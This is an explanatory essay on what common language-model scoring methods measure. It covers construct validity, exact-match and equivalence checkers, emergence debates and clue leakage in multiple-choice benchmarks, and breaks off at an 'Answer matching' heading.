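# What exact match, pass rate, pairwise preference, rubric review and model-based judging each measure

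## Scores, constructs and validity

People evaluate language models by giving them tasks and scoring their outputs. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a model, and researchers cite them as evidence of what models can do. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the outputs. This rule is the scoring method, and five kinds are in common use.

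- Exact match gives an output 1 if it equals a stored reference answer after set clean-up rules, and 0 otherwise: did the model produce that answer?
- Pass rate is the share of attempts or tasks whose output, usually computer code, passes a set of executable tests: does the output work on the cases the tests cover?
- Pairwise preference sums many choices of the better of two outputs into win rates or ratings: which output do people choose?
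- Rubric review marks a single output against a written list of criteria, often weighted: does the output meet those criteria?
- Model-based judging hands the marking to another language model, the judge model: what verdict does that model give, as a substitute for a person's?

These questions can have different answers for the same output. A program may pass all its tests even though every reviewer would prefer a tidier one. A correct answer may fail exact match because the model wrote "six" where the stored answer is "6".

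### From phenomenon to claim

Getting from a model's output to a claim about the model takes several steps, even in a simple case such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets (six). The model writes out its working, but only the number at the end is marked. Every final answer is an integer, so a program can mark it by comparing strings of characters.

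*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In one example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task that stands in for it is answering grade-school word problems with short free responses. The metric, the paper's term for the scoring method, is exact match. The claim could be that a model scoring 95% can reason mathematically.

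GSM8K tests reasoning only through maths word problems about things like cookies and cows, and exact match checks only the last number of each solution, yet people use the score to make claims about reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they object to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. They also point out that the problems require arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues dealt with this by giving their own models a calculator, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so a laboratory that leaves it out measures something slightly different under the same name.

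In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. People who rely on a model care whether it can do mathematics, and its result on a particular problem set matters to them only as evidence of that ability.

A score that poorly reflects what it is meant to measure can mislead careful people for years. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the early web-search rounds of TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems. Several teams tried using the hyperlinks between pages and concluded that they were at best no help. Hyperlinks are extremely helpful in web search, but the tasks and relevance criteria in those rounds did not resemble what people do on the web.

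### Constructs, validity and reliability

A construct is the property that a score should represent. Psychologists have long had to measure constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what investigators should check before a test is published. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

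Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Near-zero correlations between X and social class or career aims would count against that alternative. Cronbach and Meehl held that this kind of inquiry is necessary whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate. There is plainly no entirely adequate criterion for "mathematical reasoning" in a language model, so claims to measure it need the same kind of inquiry.

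Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Part of that evidence is whether the score correlates more strongly with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test. Exact match can therefore be called valid only in relation to a specific claim about what its scores measure. For example, there may be good evidence that a GSM8K score measures the ability to solve school word problems but little evidence that the same score measures logical reasoning.

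Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises classical test theory, in which an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so a value of 1 means that all the differences between observed scores come from differences in true scores. With language models, the error has several sources. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists repeated runs, paraphrased prompts and changes of random seed among the conditions under which a result should stay stable.

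Lengthening a test can raise its reliability. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long, made of equivalent items, has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Quadrupling the length of a test with reliability 0.5 therefore raises its reliability to 0.8. Lengthening a test does not fix low validity in the same way. According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), low validity produces systematic errors, and averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. For example, exact match always gives the same string the same score against a given stored answer, even when that answer is wrong.

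### Two ways for a score to miss its construct

Messick named two threats to construct validity, and both can affect the same score. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score varies with something outside the construct.

If the construct is reasoning, exact match on GSM8K underrepresents it, because the score ignores the working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to read solutions that had reached the right final answer and mark the first major mistake, if any. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4% in theirs. Exact match barely separates two of their own systems, which got the final answer wrong 23.5% and 22.3% of the time, but 19.8% of the first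 system's right-answer solutions contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These rates are noisy, since two annotators read each solution and often disagreed, but counting only the mistakes that both marked still leaves 7.9% and 4.8%. The models are old and weak by present standards, but exact match would also ignore mistakes in a better model's working.

The format of an answer can add irrelevant variance to a score. The company Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K and first marked the answers automatically, which penalised models for giving the right number in the wrong layout. According to Scale AI's *Math* page, people picked out each final answer by hand for the public leaderboard. Every model's accuracy rose, substantially for some, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which gave chatty answers. Layout had therefore caused part of the earlier differences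 between models' scores.

Messick would call this irrelevant difficulty. He also described irrelevant easiness, such as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A language model that was trained on the benchmark's questions has the same advantage.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. An answer's layout is irrelevant to a measure of mathematical ability, but following the required layout is part of the task if another program has to read the answer. Messick makes the same point about skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a narrow construct of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader one.

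Low scores deserve as much suspicion as high ones. In October 2024, researchers at Apple added a supposedly irrelevant remark to problems modelled on GSM8K, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun with new remarks, because Apple had not released its own. At first, accuracy dropped again. Two models then checked the remarks for ambiguity. One was Claude Opus, which had written them and was also among the models tested. The other, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was stricter and kept only 117 of the 945 remarks. With those 117, the accuracy of GPT-4o and two newer models fell by at most two percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rerun cannot settle what happened in 2024 because its remarks differed from Apple's, but the most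 likely explanation is that a sensible reader might have used many of the added remarks in the calculation.

### False positives and false negatives

A scorer can make two kinds of error on a single output. A false positive is an output that it accepts but should reject, and a false negative is one that it rejects but should accept. Cobbe and colleagues used the first term for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Such a solution is a false positive if the construct is sound reasoning, but not if it is only getting the right number.

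False negatives often come from a wrong reference answer. One question in SVAMP, another set of school problems, mentions 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies, then asks how many bags of cookies there are. The stored answer is 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 gets no credit.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the figure at 5% in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Their title refers to whether a model always gets easy tasks right, not to the reliability of the score.) They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model appeared to get wrong. This overlooks any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the stored answer, so their counts are minimums. Leading models at the time scored about 95% on GSM8K,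 so bad questions could account for much of the remainder. For most of the fifteen benchmarks they checked, faults in the data explained more than half of the apparent failures and had hidden the remaining, real ones.

The effect of scorer errors on the reported score depends on how good the model is. If p is the true share of acceptable outputs, n is the share of those that the scorer wrongly rejects, and f is the share of unacceptable outputs that it wrongly accepts, the reported score is p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f. When n and f are both 5%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and nearly all the distortion comes from false negatives. A model that is right 5% of the time scores 9.5%, and half of its accepted outputs are wrong.

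### Agreement between raters

A person or a judge model may disagree with another rater, so evaluators usually report how often two raters agree. The raw percentage overstates their consistency, because two raters who each say "good" most of the time will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

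κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two raters each say "good" 80% of the time and agree on 80% of items. By chance, both would say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of items and "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low figure is fair because both raters say "bad" on only 10% of items, so when one says "bad", the other agrees half the time.

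The annotators in Uesato and colleagues' study are a more extreme case. The best system's 3.4% error rate is an average over raters. The rate is 6.8% if a mistake counts when either rater marked it, and zero if both must have marked it. The two raters therefore agreed on about 93% of solutions, but kappa calculated from those figures is zero or slightly negative.

Other corrections for chance give different numbers. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that chance spreads ratings evenly over the available labels, so chance agreement for two labels is 0.5 however often each rater uses each label. The raters in the example above would get 0.6 instead of 0.375. Anyone comparing kappas from two studies should first check that both used the same formula.

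High agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but two raters can still make the same mistake. Thomas and colleagues argue that when two evaluations conflict, nobody can tell which one is wrong without measuring the validity of each. Their standard for validity is a "gold" assessor, someone who knows the subject and had the need that the system was supposed to serve.

### What benchmark authors do

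The best survey of benchmarking practice is by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model (GPT-4o mini) then screened those down to 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people also screened, the model kept eight of the nine they had judged relevant. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

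Exact match was the most common method. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used it at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. Judge models appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, usually alongside another method. Only 3.1% relied on judge models alone and 1.8% on human ratings alone. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so for most benchmarks a reader cannot tell from the paper whether a gap between two models exceeds the noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

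That last figure is less certain than its decimal place suggests. Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly selected papers and agreed 68.1% of the time over all questions, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. Kappa was 0.305 on whether the authors had assessed their benchmark's validity, and 0.512 on the more factual question of which scoring methods a paper used. The validity figure therefore supports no claim more precise than "about half", but the lead of exact match is far too large for coding errors to explain.

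The corpus ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its percentages reflect academic practice up to that year. The figure for judge models in particular may be out of date.

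## Exact match: does the output equal the reference answer?

To mark by exact match, a program extracts the answer from the output, normalises it by removing differences that should not count, such as capitalisation, and compares the result with the reference answer. This is fairly easy on GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number. Most other questions have answers that people can write in several ways, so any step can cause the program to reject a right answer or, less often, accept a wrong one.

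### Extracting the answer

Models usually write out their working, so the scoring program has to find the answer in it, typically by searching for a fixed phrase or pattern. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, did this for the hard maths test on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The prompt included five worked examples that introduced the answer with "Final answer is" and finished with "I hope it is correct", but many models didn't follow this wording. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that a correct answer got no credit if the model wrote "So it's 1/9" or put the answer in a typeset box, as DeepSeek's models usually do.

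Hugging Face then switched to a new checker, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers out of 1,324, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The old checker had mostly penalised certain model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, so the top 20 on the maths test changed drastically. The new checker also fixed faults in the two steps after extraction, so better extraction explains only part of these changes.

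Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) report a more extreme case in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, which tested tool-using models in 41 languages. Their program used a single text pattern to find tool calls. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to write "We will use Translate." instead of the required syntax, so the program could not read 76.4% of its outputs, and its measured accuracy was below 2%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised measured accuracy 26-fold, but accuracy on the readable outputs barely changed, so the gain came almost entirely from making more outputs readable. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unreadable outputs next to every headline score, and leaving a model unranked if that share exceeds about 20%.

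Failures this large are easy to spot once someone looks at the outputs, but smaller ones are easier to miss. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies on automatic scorers, cites a finding that differences in answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Two laboratories' published MATH scores can easily differ by less than that, so extraction could account for the whole gap.

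### Normalising and comparing text

The usual rules for short text answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each question is about a passage, and the answer is a stretch of words from it. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, lowercases the output and the reference answer, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. Exact match is then 1 if the output equals any of the question's reference answers.

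SQuAD also introduced a score with partial credit, token F1, which treats each string as an unordered bag of words. Let P be the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best F1, and the final score is the average over questions.

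Suppose the reference is "the Treaty of Versailles" and the model outputs "Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919". Normalisation turns these into "treaty of versailles" (three words) and "treaty of versailles signed in 1919" (six words). The strings differ, so exact match is 0. Three of the output's six words are in the reference, so precision is 0.5. All three reference words are in the output, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

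F1 gives partial credit for shared words without regard to what they mean. The output "Treaty of Paris" shares two of its three words with the same reference, so it also gets 0.67, although it names the wrong treaty. "Not the Treaty of Versailles" gets 0.86. An average F1 of 0.67 could therefore come from a model whose answers are all correct but a little wordy, or from one whose answers are all wrong but share most of their words with the reference.

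People also lose points under these rules. Each SQuAD question in the development and test sets has at least three human answers. The SQuAD paper estimates human performance by treating the second answer as a prediction and the others as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from extra phrases, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" instead of "monsoon trough", and few were real disagreements. A model could therefore agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be marked wrong on almost a quarter of the questions. Above that level, a higher exact-match score may largely reflect better guesses about how much of a phrase the annotators would copy.

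Normalisation can also remove too little or too much. *Quasar* (2017), a later collection of factual questions, used the same two metrics and penalised its human testers for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". Deleting punctuation can remove too much. It turns "3.5" into "35" and "-5" into "5", so the SQuAD script would accept 5 when the reference is −5. This hardly matters for names and phrases copied from a passage, but it would be a serious fault in an arithmetic test.

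*Quasar* argues that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful despite such errors. That holds only if the errors affect all the systems about equally, which they did not on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Checking mathematical equivalence

Tidying the text cannot turn "1/2" into "0.5", so checkers for mathematics convert each answer into a mathematical expression and compare the expressions. A symbolic check uses algebra software, often the Python library SymPy, to test whether the two can be rearranged into the same form, for example by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to zero. A numerical check evaluates both expressions and accepts the answer if the values are close enough.

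Conversion and comparison can both fail. The leaderboard's old scorer already used SymPy, but its conversion step parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 and could not parse intervals, matrices or "100%". Its comparison step rejected 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 because it did not allow for rounding, and it rejected "k = 1" when the reference was 1.

Other cases require the question as well as the two answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a geometry problem where the reference is π/4 and the output is 45°. These are the same angle, but the answers alone don't show that π/4 is in radians. In another example, the reference is the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the output is the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. People can add rules for such cases, but models continue to produce answers in forms the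 rules don't cover.

Tolerance for rounding can also let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that tries an exact string match first, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then a symbolic comparison. The tolerance lets the checker accept 0.3333 for 1/3, but also 10,001 for 10,000, since those differ by exactly 0.01%. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one that it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. A maths test should catch these errors, because being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would solve the problem.

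### How often checkers err

A checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. (In token F1, both terms refer to words rather than whole answers.) In their October 2026 synthesis, Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have a precision of 0.99 or more and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, but that recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science.

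All these figures come from Huang and colleagues. They took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets, had several models answer them, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including some science questions, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The recall figures are for answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

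| Checker | Recall, mean of four maths sets | Recall, hardest maths set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Because the checkers give almost no false positives, the reported score is roughly the true score multiplied by recall. A model that is right on 90% of maths questions would score about 77% with the first checker and 84% with the third. A model that is right on 90% of the science questions would score about 32% with the first checker and 52% with the second, so its reported score would mostly reflect the checker.

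Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted 92% of the correct answers from models that reason at length, and a larger share from weaker ones. They think this is because the stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are harder to match by rule. A difference like this can reverse a ranking. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82.8% if the checker accepts 92% of its correct answers. A model that is right 86% of the time scores 84.3% if the checker accepts 98% of its correct answers.

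These figures leave out errors in the reference answers, because GPT-4o was told to compare each answer with the reference without solving the problem. A wrong reference therefore counted as right. The faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues found in GSM8K and other benchmarks would add errors that these figures don't count.

Gupta and Joshi also report an audit from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 87,000 of 226,000 rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. Xu, Li and colleagues had a small DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times. They kept the responses that had a readable final answer but had been rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based program. Two other language models then judged each one, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer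 or the reference, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% is a share of the responses that the checker rejected, although the abstract of *TinyV* gives it as a share of all the model's responses. Of the more than one million responses the model produced, fewer than one in ten were correct answers that the checker rejected. That is broadly in line with Huang and colleagues' recall figures. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the responses that both models had accepted and found only one mistake, but the count could still be somewhat low because this check could not reveal correct responses that either model had missed.

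Xin's audit tested checkers without labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and recording whether each checker accepted the rewrite as equal to the original. Any rejection was therefore a mistake. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, including some on deliberately wrong answers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of them used the same library, Math-Verify, with one set to read mathematical typesetting and the other to read plain expressions. These two disagreed on 49.9% of cases, and because every rewrite was equal to its original, one of them was wrong each time.

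Differences in whitespace and punctuation, which have little to do with mathematics, caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify's default configuration. Adding a full stop sometimes made it reject an answer it had just accepted. The 93.0% partly reflects Xin's choice of rewrites, half of which were of this kind, but rejecting 37.2% of them is still a poor result. A much simpler program that only tidies strings rejected 4.4% of the same rewrites.

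The rates from this audit do not apply to benchmark scores. Real models do not add stray full stops and line breaks as often as Xin's rewrites did, and 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic (without those, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%). Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four acceptance rates cover somewhat different inputs. The audit does establish that a checker's configuration can matter a great deal. Papers rarely report it, and Xin reasonably asks them to give the checker's name, version and settings.

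Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the easiest fix is to recheck the outputs they reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a language model and gained about three points of recall. An evaluator with only a few hundred rejected outputs could read them instead.

### Long answers and sudden jumps

Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, which matters most when the answer is long. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a single wrong step spoils the result, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole task right is p²⁰, which is 1% when p is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. If a series of models improved steadily at the individual steps, their exact match scores would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, as if the later models had suddenly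 learned the task.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had reported abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric had produced most of these sudden jumps in ability. They scored the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems in two ways. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size, while the number of wrong tokens (the pieces of text that a model outputs one at a time) fell smoothly.

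Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 1% will score zero on a 50-question test more often than not, which looks like a complete lack of ability. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues' third piece of evidence is weaker. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact string match or a similar all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. That figure would be stronger evidence if they had compared it with the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two metrics. They also acknowledge that a model's errors on successive tokens are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation, though it matched the shape of the published curves.

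Several replies argue that the metric does not fully explain the jumps. The 2022 paper had already rescored three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit and found the same jumps. But one of those metrics, ROUGE, is on Schaeffer and colleagues' list of scores that can distort a smooth trend, which weakens this evidence.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the model's loss (its average error at predicting its training text) fell to about 2.2, after which accuracy rose. The same turning point appeared when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right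 option, a continuous metric that can rise by any small amount. GSM8K scores began to rise at about the same loss, but Du and colleagues tested continuous metrics only on two multiple-choice sets, so their results provide little direct evidence about exact match on long answers.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to do addition that differ only in their random seed. Their exact match scores fell into two clusters. The researchers then replaced exact match with the model's largest error on any single token, a continuous score that is still poor if even one token is badly wrong. The clusters remained, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the only cause of the split in this case.

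*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that scores on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, still jumped under a different metric. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, which seems right on this evidence.

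The threshold effect may not fully explain a large gap in scores. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) tested nine systems on six questions, counting an answer as correct only if both of its parts were right. Eight systems got none of the questions right and the ninth got all six, which the paper attributes to the metric. But requiring both parts to be right is a fairly mild distortion. A system that got each part right half the time, independently, would average 1.5 correct answers out of six. For one system to score six while the others scored zero, they must have differed a lot in the underlying skill as well.

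*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability has emerged. It also suggests looking at easy and hard questions separately, since pooling them can also create an apparent threshold. Exact match can still be the right score for a long answer, because a 20-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Models did become useful for such sums rather suddenly, but that doesn't show that the underlying skill appeared suddenly.

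### Right answers and sound reasoning

Even a perfect checker assesses only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues' annotators found wrong steps in GSM8K solutions that had reached the right number. In more advanced mathematics, the task is often to produce the reasoning itself. For example, one doctoral-level problem asks for a proof that a function meeting certain conditions is a polynomial. Because the question states the conclusion, a program that compared only final statements would pass every attempt.

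That problem comes from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 245 proof problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The researchers removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions, which a model can answer correctly without a valid argument. An automatic system trained on about 2,000 expert annotations reads each proof in full. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral problems. These scores date from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

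The scores are well below the same models' results on HMMT, a student competition that asks for final answers. Much of the gap probably comes from harder problems, because the models also did better on USAMO, which requires proofs, and Kong and colleagues had discarded problems that leading models consistently solved. The comparison therefore does not show how much bad reasoning answer-only marking hides. Uesato and colleagues' study gives a much cleaner estimate of that, because it marked the same solutions both by answer and by steps.

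Marking whole proofs also produces errors. Kong and colleagues' system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every check does. This catches more subtle mistakes, but a single wrong rejection fails a sound proof. If each check wrongly rejected a sound proof 5% of the time, independently, the eight together would reject about a third of sound proofs. Real checks make correlated errors, so the true figure should be lower. On proofs held back for testing, the system's verdicts had an F1 of 82.1 against the experts' labels. Rule-based answer checkers do better than that on most maths datasets, so an evaluator who switches from final answers to whole proofs measures reasoning more directly but marks somewhat less accurately.

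Which mistakes should count is also not obvious. The experts in this study separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They read every proof to the end because the first error was often not the one that mattered. Counting right answers understates how much reasoning is unsound, but counting every solution that contains a mistake would overstate it.

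### When exact match measures its construct

Exact match is a good measure of whether a model can answer a question correctly when the question has one short answer that can be written in only a few ways, such as a whole number, a date or, in many cases, a name. It is less suited to free-form explanations and, at least with the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, to most answers in general science. For those, evaluators tend to offer fixed options or have a model compare the output's meaning with the reference answer's.

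Even for short answers, exact match requires correct references and a program that finds an answer in nearly every output. The checker must also accept about the same share of correct answers from each model. Otherwise, a gap between two scores may reflect a difference in formatting. An evaluator can test this by reading a sample of each model's rejected outputs, and should repeat the test for every new model because the checker may accept a different share of its correct answers.

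## Multiple choice, answer matching and guessing

Exact match works poorly for questions whose answers can be phrased in many ways. Multiple choice avoids this problem by asking the model to pick the correct answer from a list that includes several wrong ones. The scoring program then only has to compare the letter the model picked with the correct letter.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, use sets to explain what this changes. Let A_Q be the set of all outputs that correctly answer a question Q. A model responds to Q with R, and the scorer has to decide whether R is in A_Q. Comparing strings is enough if A_Q has only one member, but for most questions it has too many members to list.

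A multiple-choice question supplies one correct answer, a, from A_Q and several wrong answers, called distractors. The model reads Q and all the options together, and gets credit only if it picks a. This makes marking trivial, but it changes the task from producing any member of A_Q to telling a apart from a few particular wrong answers. Telling them apart is also easier than checking an answer on its own. Any model that can check answers can go through the options until one passes, but a model may be able to pick the best option without knowing whether a single answer is right.

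The options can even reveal the answer. One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume. Nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is just "0", so a model could pick it as the odd one out without knowing any thermodynamics.

### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick that answer without seeing the question, then tested it on options it had not seen in training.

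| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The last column gives s, the share of questions for which the model could identify the right option, assuming it guessed blindly on the rest. Its accuracy would then be s + (1 − s)c, where c is the accuracy expected from chance, so s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Chandak and colleagues treat the uncorrected accuracy as a lower bound on the share of questions that a model can solve from the options, but it is a little high for a lower bound because it includes lucky guesses. The corrected figures are probably still underestimates, since a better classifier might find more clues.

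Adding distractors doesn't necessarily help. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten using wrong answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the options revealed more about which answer was correct. Removing suspect questions can fail too. Other researchers selected questions from HellaSwag, an older commonsense test, to create GoldenSwag, a subset meant to reduce such faults. The trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

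These results show that right and wrong options differ in ways that a small model can learn, but not that models use those differences when they can see the question. Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier to find them, and the same model without that training scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may try to solve it instead. On the entropy question, Google's Gemma 3 calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose the nearest, 3.2, rather than the conspicuous "0". Some of the classifier's success may also reflect real knowledge, because anyone who knows the subject can rule out an option that is false in itself.

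Chance is the wrong baseline for these tests, because a model can score 41% on MMLU-Pro, about four times chance, without reading the questions.

Models can also pick up clues from the rest of the prompt. For *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and chose each "correct" answer at random. Guessing would score about 25%, but all thirteen open models tested averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%. The researchers had put the correct answer in the same position in the test questions and in the five worked examples at the start of the prompt, so a model could succeed by copying the pattern. The 95% scores show that models will exploit such a pattern if it exists, but ordinary benchmarks rarely make one so obvious.

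Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. Several models dropped to near chance on the nonsense questions, though some stayed around 50%. On real benchmarks, accuracy barely fell and varied much less when the options changed places. This improvement takes little effort, but the model still sees the options, so an unusually long or oddly formatted right answer remains a clue.

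### Answer matching

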